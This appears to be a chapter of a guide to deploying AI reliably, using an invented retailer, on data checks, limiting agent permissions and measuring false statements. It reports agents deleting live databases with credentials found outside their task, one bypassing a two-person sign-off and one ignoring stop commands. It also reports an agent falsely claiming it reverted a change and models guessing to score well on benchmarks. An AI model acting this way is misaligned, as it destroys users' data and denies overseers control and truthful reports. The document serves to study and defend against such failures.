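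The benchmark scored answers strictly, marking "United States" wrong where the reference answer was "American", and most models ran with reasoning switched off. It therefore overstates how often a business would get a harmful answer, but the gap between valid and correct answers is too large for strict scoring alone to explain. For the retailer, a valid record with the wrong order number is worse than an unreadable one, because the refund program will act on it. One of the 21 models appears to come from the researchers' own company, though it finished sixth.

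### What bad data cost Unity

Unity Software makes tools for building video games and also runs an advertising business. According to Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), two problems hurt that business early in 2022. A fault in the platform made its advertising tool, Audience Pinpointer, less accurate. The company also lost the value of part of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer.

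Unity estimated the damage at about $110 million for 2022, with roughly 60% falling in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The estimate covers the bad data, the platform fault and the delay to new features while staff made repairs, and the chief executive gave no separate figures.

Correcting a bad record doesn't fix a model that has already learned from it. Recovery was expected to be slow because the company had to rebuild its data, then train and improve its models, and then wait for customers to increase their spending.

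Later figures are harder to interpret. In May, Unity lowered its forecast for the year's revenue to between $1.35 billion and $1.425 billion (*Company delivered record quarter with $320 million in revenue*, 2022). On its next quarterly call, Unity (2022) said it had fixed the data problems, but it cut the forecast again, to between $1.3 billion and $1.35 billion. It blamed the economy and the difficulty of predicting when advertising revenue would recover. We can't tell how much of the second cut, if any, was a delayed effect of the faults.

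### Six checks, in order

The retailer should start with data contracts. A data contract is an agreement, enforced by software, between the team that supplies data and the teams that use it. For the refund amount, it could require a whole number of US cents that is never missing and at most an hour old. It could also require 30 days' notice of any change. The model's output also needs a contract, which should require an order number from this customer's account, an amount in cents and a reason from a fixed list.

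A contract only protects users whom the supplier knows about. Suppose the marketing team uses the fraud scores to decide who gets discounts, without telling the team that supplies them. An improvement to the fraud model would change who gets discounts, and neither team would expect it. Sculley and colleagues call such users "undeclared consumers" and suggest access restrictions, which would force the marketing team to ask first.

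The next step is to add range checks, both on single values and on whole files. A file check can count rows, duplicates and empty fields and compare the counts with those from yesterday's file. Each check needs a planned response for when it fails. Cloudflare's limit of 200 features was a sort of range check, but the software crashed when the file exceeded it. Keeping the previous file would have been better, and engineers eventually restored service by putting an earlier version back. The retailer could ignore a missing phone number but should have staff handle any refund with a missing amount.

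For end-to-end tests, the team saves past requests without personal details, adds the correct result for each and runs them through the whole chain with the payment service in test mode. The collection should include cheap items, discounted orders, scanned documents, very long messages and a case where the payment service never replies. A test case with a $4.20 brush and a correct refund of $4.20 would expose the unit error before any customer saw it. To find mismatched processing, the team can run the same records through the training code and the live code and compare the resulting values.

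Requests also have to be safe to repeat, or a lost reply can cause a double refund, as in the retailer's failure analysis. The refund program should give each refund a unique key and send the same key with every attempt. The payment service stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying twice. The key shouldn't be based only on the order number, because that would block a legitimate refund for a second item. The program should also wait longer after each failed attempt and eventually give up, because retries can overload a service that is recovering. After Cloudflare restored its file, for example, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded its customer dashboard.

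Version pinning means requesting an exact version of a model, library or data source, and never "the latest". The retailer should pin everything that its recorded cases covered, including the assistant's instructions. Sculley and colleagues recommend the same for data that another team controls: keep a frozen copy until someone has checked the new one. The copy grows stale in the meantime, and someone has to maintain it. Pinning a model also has an end date, because providers retire old versions. A named person should track that date and test the replacement well before it. (A provider can also change how it runs a pinned model, which the discussion of updates covers.)

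The last check is whether the retailer has a tested fallback for when the assistant fails. Staff couldn't handle all 10,000 daily conversations, which would take 500 hours at three minutes each, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. A workable fallback might collect refund requests in a form for later and send only reports of dangerous products to staff straight away.

The fallback shouldn't depend on whatever broke the main system. During the outage, Cloudflare switched some services to an older version of its traffic software, which reduced the harm even though that version had the same bad file. Old code left in a system can also be dangerous. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Knight's system wasn't an AI system, but its loss is a good reason to test fallbacks,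 for example by switching off the retailer's assistant at a quiet time and checking that the form still works.

### The join with people

A correct output can still reach the wrong person. Of the 19 applications in Shao and colleagues' study that ran system commands, 10 violated users' privacy. The language model typically had broad access of its own, and the software didn't check whose request it was serving. The retailer's assistant could make the same mistake by giving one customer an accurate account of another customer's orders. Each lookup should use the access rights of the customer who is logged in. (Limits on what an agent may change come later.)

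Output can also arrive too late. Even a perfect sales forecast is useless at 9 a.m. if the buyers placed their orders at 8. The delay is more serious if the assistant correctly forwards a report of a sparking kettle to the product safety team at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody opens the mailbox until 9 a.m. on Monday. The report has then waited 63 hours, although the retailer's rule requires it to reach the team the same day.

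This handover needs a contract as well, with a named recipient, a deadline, an acknowledgement and a deputy who gets the report if the recipient doesn't acknowledge it. The retailer can test it by sending a made-up report on a Saturday night and timing how long a person takes to reply.

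## Limiting what AI agents can change

An AI agent acts on its own output, whereas a model that only answers questions does harm when someone acts on its answer. The harm from an agent's mistakes therefore depends largely on what it can do with its tools.

### From a wrong guess to a lost record

Suppose the invented retailer asks an agent to remove discontinued products from its online catalogue. The catalogue has no field for discontinued products, so the model treats every out-of-stock product as discontinued. Of the 3,000 products out of stock, 400 have only sold out. This error leads to a loss in four steps.

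1. The model plans to find every product with no stock and delete it.
2. The agent obtains a credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. The harness may supply the token, or the agent may find one in a file.
3. The model writes a tool call, here a request to delete 3,000 records, and the harness sends it.
4. The database checks that the token is valid and allows deletion, then deletes the records.

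None of these steps checks whether the model guessed correctly. The model wrongly treated sold-out products as discontinued, and its permission to delete them made the error more damaging. If its access token had only allowed it to hide products, the same guess would have taken 400 items off sale until somebody restored them. The retailer can't prevent every wrong guess, but it can limit the damage by choosing a token with fewer permissions.

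### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The account below comes mainly from the company's founder, Jer Crane, partly as retold by The Daily WTF.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
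2. It settled on deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) and creating it again.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The token also worked for every other operation in the API of Railway, the company that hosted the database. (An API is the interface through which programs send requests.)
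5. The agent sent one request to delete the volume, which held the live data. Railway's system obeyed without asking for confirmation.
6. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they went too.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, put the time for the deletion at roughly nine seconds.

On Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the details that matter most for prevention. The agent found a long-lived token on disk, and the API deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the agent used the API, which lacked that protection.

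Neither account can establish why the agent chose deletion. The agent later wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given", but a model's explanation of its earlier output is also generated text and may be as wrong as that output was.

Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS got back. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Railway still couldn't say after 30 hours whether recovery was possible. Crane wrote at that stage that his most recent usable backup was three months old. The automatically generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". But Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway has recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. The later version is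 probably right, since the customer and the host agree on it and the OECD's summary may rest on earlier news stories. Even so, PocketOS needed the host's engineers to recover what a single request had deleted.

### Replit and later cases

A different limit was missing in the July 2025 deletion on Replit, which is listed in the Agent Incident Registry. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during the freeze on changes. Unlike the PocketOS agent, which used a token that nobody had meant to give it, the Replit agent could already change the live database, and the freeze evidently did not remove that access.

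Wang and colleagues describe several other cases, drawn from public reports.

| Agent | What happened | Which limit failed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro | While fixing a bug in December 2025, it deleted and recreated an environment, which took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours | It had an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a two-person sign-off |
| Google's Antigravity | While clearing one project's cache, it deleted an entire drive partition | The command bypassed the recycle bin, and recovery mostly failed |
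| Claude Cowork | While tidying a desktop, it removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs | The user couldn't see which files it was removing |
| OpenClaw | It deleted more than 200 emails from a user's inbox | The user's repeated commands to stop had no effect |

Amazon's case is the most worrying for a careful organisation because Amazon already had a control in place. Software enforced the two-person rule, but the agent had inherited the permissions of someone who could bypass it.

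### What the studies can and can't count

Anecdotes like these show that such deletions happen. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues (public problem reports) from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools to find out what usually goes wrong. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates. Human reviewers then confirmed 547 failures that arose in ordinary work, with no attacker.

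They rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. More than 65% occurred during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. The most common kinds were violating a constraint or instruction (221 reports), performing a destructive operation (134) and evading an access control (100). A report could count under more than one kind. Some of the damage was financial. One agent set up a $375-a-month database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400.

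Like counts drawn from news reports, these figures aren't failure rates. They also exaggerate severity if people report serious failures more readily than minor ones. Suppose agents lose data in one session in 10,000 and merely annoy the user in one in ten. Half of the users whose data is lost file a report, as does one in 1,000 of those who are annoyed. A million sessions would then produce 50 reports of lost data and 100 of annoyance. A third of the reports would involve lost data, although agents lost data in only 0.01% of sessions.

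The share for each task isn't a failure rate either. Bug fixing may dominate the reports because it is dangerous, or because developers ask agents to fix a lot of bugs. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this limit, though elsewhere they conclude that the ability to alter code significantly raises the likelihood of a breakdown. Their data can't support that, but it's reasonable to believe something close to it, because an agent that can't write to a database can't delete anything from it.

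In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 projects for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, and the agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of them. In 90.5% of all episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse.

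Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,900 sessions, a far smaller proportion than 170 cases of data loss in 547. The categories aren't identical, but most of the gap probably comes from how the cases entered each collection. If the figure carried over, a company whose 50 developers each ran ten sessions a day would have one episode roughly every four working days.

This finding may not apply to other settings. The developers chose to publish their sessions, so the sample includes few private company systems. The language model's severity ratings matched those of human experts only 64% of the time, which makes a count as small as 11 unreliable. The developers were also watching their agents. In 91% of the cases where the record shows a problem being resolved, the agent corrected it only after the developer objected, and an agent that works overnight has nobody there to object.

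Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public archives into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when a person was involved at each step and when the agent worked largely alone. They mainly conclude that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how an organisation sets up the agent as well as on the model. In 60 incidents, somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved an agent working largely alone. The researchers don't treat these counts as failure rates.

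An experiment can measure how often agents overstep, but only on its own test cases. For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 harmless requests that an agent could complete without overstepping, each with an opportunity to do too much. One request was to tidy a folder that held two junk files and, among other things, an old file with the only copy of some live credentials. They counted how often agents took an action that the request hadn't authorised across about 7,500 runs.

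The software around the model affected the rate of overstepping more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which requests confirmation before continuing. Rates in OpenHands ranged from 0.2% to 4.5% across three models. In the three more permissive products, they ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% across all the models tested. This is good evidence that a deployer can reduce overstepping without waiting for a better model.

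The absolute figures deserve less weight. Every scenario contained a temptation, and the tests ran with permission gates off. A person rechecked a sample of 50 runs and found that about a quarter of the alleged violations were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. *SNARE* (2026) gives a rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs, but it uses scenarios generated to provoke this behaviour.

### Why a written rule doesn't enforce a limit

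Adding "never delete live data" to an agent's instructions after a deletion makes some outputs less likely, but it doesn't change what the database allows. The language model receives the rule as text, along with the user's request and the contents of files, while the database checks only the access token. Wang and colleagues describe a ban in a prompt as one request that the agent weighs against others.

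Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a passage that stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 15.8% of runs without the passage and 3.9% with it. For GLM-4.6, the rate fell from 17.1% to zero.

The instruction is therefore worth writing, but no failures in 76 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%. When the scenarios also varied in other respects, the benefit for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Even a rule that held in 99.9% of conversations would fail about ten times a day across the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations.

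Instructions are best for things that no permission can express, such as how to word an apology. Where a permission can enforce a rule, the retailer should use both an instruction and a permission. For example, it can tell the catalogue agent not to delete products and also give it a token that doesn't allow deletion.

### Permissions and credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program has only the permissions that its task needs. The retailer might set these:

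| Agent | Can read | Can change | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | Orders of the customer who is logged in | Refunds to the original card, up to $500 each and $18,000 a day in total | Prices, other customers' orders |
| Catalogue agent | Products and stock levels | Whether a product is visible | Deletion, orders, payments |
| Coding agent | Code and a test database | A separate copy of the code, and the test database | The live database, payments, backups |

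The daily total matters because refunds that are each within the limit can still add up to a ruinous sum. Ten thousand conversations with a $500 refund each would come to $5 million. If genuine refunds normally total about $12,000 a day, the dish-brush fault, which overpaid by $8,316 a day, would push the total to the $18,000 cap before the day was over, even if nobody knew the cause.

A token can also allow more than its label suggests. PocketOS thought its token was only for web domains, and Crane says nothing on Railway's token creation page warned him that it could do more. The retailer should test each new token by trying an action it shouldn't allow, such as deleting an empty test volume with a domain token.

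Test and live systems need separate accounts and credentials, and the machine on which the coding agent works should hold no live credentials, because the agent may look for them. In one *SNARE* scenario, all four agents tested leaked live credentials when asked only to move a database to a new structure. Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar case in actual use. An agent investigating an authorisation error took secrets from a file on the developer's machine and put them into a command, which exposed them in outside logs.

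Short-lived credentials limit the damage when one is left exposed. Since the deletion, Railway has promoted a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and asks for consent to specific permissions, according to daily.dev. A token with a 15-minute lifetime would probably have expired before the PocketOS agent found it. Expiry does not protect against a valid token with too many permissions, though, since the deletion took only nine seconds.

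Each agent also needs its own identity, so that it doesn't inherit the rights of whoever gave it the task. If a change needs two people's approval, the agent and the employee who started it should count as one person.

Narrow permissions have a cost. The agent will sometimes lack access that it needs, and staff will be tempted to solve the problem by giving it everything. A better answer is to add the missing permission for one task and let it expire. Caution doesn't necessarily make an agent less useful, either. In Qu and colleagues' benchmark, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks, while the other three products completed between 69.9% and 73.5%. (The OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out, so its small lead may not be real.)

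### Previews and confirmation

A preview calculates what a change would do before it happens. For the catalogue agent, it could read "3,000 products will disappear from the shop, including 400 that sold in the past week". The recent sales reveal the agent's wrong guess, even to someone who doesn't know how the agent made it.

The tool has to produce the preview, because the agent's own description may repeat the error or introduce a new one. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, a developer told an agent to add code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. The agent then reported that it had reversed the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that tools show the actual difference between file versions before a critical edit and accept a claim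 of success only with evidence such as a command log.

Some changes should also wait for a person to confirm them. The service that carries out the change should enforce the wait, however the request arrives. Railway's protection for its website didn't help when the agent used the API. The agent must not be able to confirm the change itself, so confirmation should require a staff member's own login, on a system the agent can't reach.

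An alternative is to let the agent run while someone watches, ready to stop it. Research on failed runs suggests that a watcher who waits for something to look wrong will often be too late. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed attempts at test tasks by agents that work through typed commands. Half the runs had made the decisive error by step 7, and half were past recovery by about step 12, but it was about step 16 before half had shown any outward sign of failure. These were failures to complete a task, most of which involved nothing as drastic as a deletion, and the models date from 2025.

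### Do people read what they approve?

Requiring users to confirm an agent's actions can fail because people stop reading the requests. If a coding agent asks its user for approval 200 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful request about once every ten working days. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes a day. Most people would soon click "yes" by habit, and the company would have a record of human approval for harmful actions that nobody had checked.

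Wang and colleagues make this argument too, and warn that people can start approving requests without checking them. Their incidents don't measure how quickly or how often this happens. In the closest case, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged on his fatal trip, despite 13 warnings. One accident in a different kind of system is weak evidence about office software, but it fits the worry that people come to ignore repeated warnings. The good results for OpenHands don't resolve this concern, because Qu and colleagues didn't test how carefully people read the requests they approve.

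The objection is convincing if the agent asks for confirmation of every change, but much weaker if it asks about only a few. If permissions block most dangerous actions and the agent can make reversible changes freely, it might make four requests a day, and spending two minutes on each would take eight minutes. The retailer could require confirmation only for changes that it can't undo or that affect more than, say, 100 records.

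The retailer can also make requests harder to approve by reflex by having employees type the number of products about to be deleted instead of clicking "yes". To check whether staff are paying attention, it could insert a weekly request that they ought to reject, such as the deletion of a dummy product labelled "do not delete", and record what they do. If they approve it, confirmation isn't protecting anything and the agent needs tighter permissions.

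### Keeping changes reversible

The remaining safeguards apply after a harmful change has got through. Delayed deletion hides a record at once but keeps it for a fixed period, during which anyone authorised can restore it. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API now holds deleted data for 48 hours, as its website already did. If the API had done so in April, the PocketOS deletion would have caused only a short outage.

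The delay before deleted records are permanently erased has to be longer than the longest period when nobody is checking the system. If an agent deletes the retailer's supplier records at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before staff return. A week would be safer. The agent's token must not allow it to shorten the delay or purge the deleted records.

Delayed deletion doesn't protect against overwriting, such as an agent setting every price in the catalogue to zero. To make overwrites reversible, the database needs to keep earlier versions of each record, and the coding agent should save a checkpoint before it starts work, as Al Hasan and Biswas recommend.

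Backups are the last resort, and only if the agent can't reach them. They should be in a different account, and the program that writes them should be able to add new copies without being able to delete old ones. How often it runs determines how much the retailer could lose. With nightly backups, the most would be about a day of orders, compared with the three months that PocketOS faced before Railway recovered its data. Somebody also has to practise restoring a backup, since a file that nobody has ever restored may turn out to be incomplete. (The wider work of recovery comes later.)

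Some actions can't be undone by restoring a backup. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a booking system, and couldn't give the place back. The retailer's agents could make a similar mistake by emailing a customer's address to the wrong person. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes would give a program time to check them or a person time to cancel them. After that, the emails can't be recalled, so actions of this kind need the narrowest permissions and the highest priority for human review.

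## Measuring and reducing false statements

An assistant that can't change records can still cause a loss if a customer relies on a false statement it wrote. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered an airline to compensate a customer who had relied on such a statement.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes a false statement by an airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a bereavement fare on Air Canada's website that day. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it gave no such discount after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and got no refund. The following February, an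 employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because a chatbot is part of the company's website and the company is responsible for everything there. Air Canada also said the correct rule was on the linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

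The award was $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total the tribunal used, so Moffatt seems to have been slightly short-changed.)

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. A language model may have generated the false 90-day rule, or a scripted program may have repeated an employee's mistake. The airline was liable either way, but how to fix the chatbot would depend on the cause.

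### How false statements arise

During pretraining, a language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It usually reproduces facts that appear often in that text, but when a fact is rare or missing, it can still produce an answer in the right form. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

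A statement can also be out of date. If the retailer shortened its return period from 90 days to 30 last month, a model trained last year may still give the old figure. Looking up the current policy fixes this if the software finds the right page. Otherwise the model may accurately repeat an outdated policy, a page about another shop or a joke.

Summaries can introduce errors by merging two claims or dropping a qualification, as when "We don't refund opened software unless it is faulty" becomes "we don't refund opened software". Apple ran into this problem with an iPhone feature that condensed several news alerts into one line. In December 2024, the BBC complained about a summary, shown under its name, which falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries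 for news and entertainment apps, so readers saw the publishers' own wording again.

### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that two stages of development produce hallucinations: pretraining creates the errors, and later training and testing reward models for guessing.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing a correct answer with the easier task of telling valid answers from errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid answers and half are random errors. To make a language model take it, count an answer as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. The model's own error rate when it writes answers then obeys

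error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misclassified) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces the answers it classifies as valid and how often those answers occur in the training text.

Suppose the model has never seen a particular birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. No date's probability exceeds 1/364, so the model rejects the true date along with the false ones and gets half the test wrong. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0, or about 99.5%. The actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. If the training text always gave a date, δ for that model would be 1, and the formula would no longer imply any errors.

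The share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many birthdays are missing from it, which is hard to count directly. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that models are well known for inventing references, even though most publications are mentioned many times. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. That may be right, but a theory that allows either rare facts or a poor model as the cause can fit almost any pattern of errors.

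Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Their later paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but it scored slightly lower for accuracy.

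Training on human ratings can also encourage false statements. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a reward that favours long and confident answers pushes a model towards detailed fabrications. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters also prefer answers that agree with them. A later discussion of updates covers a model that became too agreeable.

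The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers in mainstream tests and state the penalty in the question.

### The case against a scoring fix

Better scoring can't give a model the ability to identify its wrong answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) base their argument in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right at every confidence level, so that answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

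A simulated model was well calibrated but wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. The size of this loss depends on AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The simulated model scored 0.71. Published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 the model would lose about 28% of its correct answers.

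An experiment in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues helps to judge between the two positions. Four models from 2025 answered the SimpleQA questions, first normally and then with a consistency check. For the check, each model wrote two independent answers, judged whether they agreed, and gave no answer if they didn't. The percentages below come from subtracting the paper's rounded scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

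| Model | Right, normally | Wrong, normally | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some correct answers, which lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a company that chose models by accuracy alone would have rejected the check. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument. But even after this loss, between about 13% and 37% of the answers the models still gave were wrong, as Yona and colleagues would expect.

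Just stating the penalty in the instructions also raised scores. With one point off for each wrong answer, GPT-5 scored 0.05 per question when the instructions didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when they did. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Mentioning the penalty gave the models no new information about the answers, so some of their guessing was avoidable.

It is still unclear how much scoring contributes to the problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 theory names both ignorance and the reward for guessing as causes but doesn't separate their effects by experiment. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a commercial objection from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who says the fix could raise costs sharply and frequent admissions of ignorance could drive users away.

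Some researchers argue that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof that no language model can avoid it on every input, where hallucination means any mismatch between the model and the truth. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating by using a database of answers and a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be true if the proof counts "I don't know" as a mismatch. A definition that doesn't count it is more useful to a retailer, because declining to answer a customer is very different from giving a false answer.

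Yona and colleagues propose a third option besides answering and abstaining, which is to express doubt in words that match the model's actual uncertainty. "I think this kettle fits a 13-amp socket, but check the label" may be more helpful than no answer. Expressing doubt doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong, and it suits some tasks badly. A customer who asks about the return period needs the actual number, and when an agent issues a refund, saying it was unsure doesn't undo the refund.

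### Counting false claims

An answer can contain several claims, so marking the whole answer right or wrong isn't enough. Suppose the invented retailer's assistant writes: "You can return the toaster within 90 days. Our returns page says you need the receipt. We'll refund your original card. It's our best-selling toaster." A reviewer splits this into four claims and looks for each in the retailer's documents.

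| Claim | What the documents say | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The return period is 90 days | The returns page says 30 | False |
| The returns page requires a receipt | Only the warranty terms mention a receipt | Wrongly attributed |
| The refund goes to the original card | The returns page says so | Supported |
| It is the best-selling toaster | Nothing about sales | Unsupported |

The repair depends on the verdict. An unsupported claim may be true, in which case the retailer might add the missing fact to its documents. A wrongly attributed claim can also be true, but a customer who follows the reference won't find it there. If the reviewer labelled them all "hallucination", the team wouldn't know whether to look at the documents, the search software or the model.

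The rate of false statements also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. In this example, a quarter of the claims are false, but 100% of the answers are false if one false claim is enough to count an answer as false. If each answer contained ten claims, and each claim independently had a 2% chance of being false, about 18% of answers would contain a false claim (1 − 0.98^10). A vendor could advertise the 2% rate and a critic could report the 18% rate from the same data.

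Another language model can do much of this work. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) includes instructions for a model to list every claim in an answer, compare each with the supplied text and note anything unsupported or contradicted. This check finds departures from the supplied text but not errors in the text itself, so an answer copied from an outdated returns page would pass. The retailer therefore also needs to compare the supplied text with a current, authoritative source, such as the policy that its legal team has approved. The discussion of monitoring covers further questions about estimating a rate from a sample of live answers.

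### Errors in news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest human reviews of AI answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context. According to DW, Germany's international broadcaster, they asked common questions such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" and didn't know which assistant had written each answer.

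| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem | 20% |

The 81% comes from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and the other figures come from AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. The 45% includes missing references and poor context, so it isn't a rate of false statements. The 20%, which covers invented details and outdated information, is closer to one.

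Gemini accounts for much of the overall result. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of sourcing. Its rate of significant sourcing problems was 72%, while every other assistant's was below 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of theirs on average. So the choice of assistant mattered a great deal, at least at the time.

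An earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers. ASIS International gives 37% for the later study, but the overall rate in that study was 45%, so the 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part. In their full report, the EBU and BBC say there have been improvements but warn against directly comparing the results from all the broadcasters with the BBC's first study.

The reviewers also had a stake in the result. They knew they were grading AI, they work for organisations whose reporting the assistants use, and the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to act, as DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* notes. Hiding the assistants' names makes the comparison between products fairer, but reviewers could still grade all four too strictly. Even if half of the major accuracy problems were judged too harshly, one answer in ten would still be seriously wrong, which is far too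 many for a service people use to follow the news. DW adds that the EBU is looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. This would be worthwhile because assistants change quickly and the 2025 figures will soon be out of date.

### Results for 2026 models

More recent tests show large differences between systems. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) gave agents financial tasks based on real requests and checked the individual claims in their answers. Hallucinated claims appeared in at most 3.1% of responses from four set-ups that ran GPT models in Codex CLI, a coding harness, and in at least 16.5% of responses from eight other set-ups.

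Checking the claims changed the ranking. When graders only scored how well an answer met the task's requirements, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a harness called Pi, came first. It fell to fourth once the score took hallucinations into account, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from fifth to first. A company that had picked the winner by the simpler score would have chosen a system with far more invented facts. (Systems next to each other in the ranking may not differ by more than chance.)

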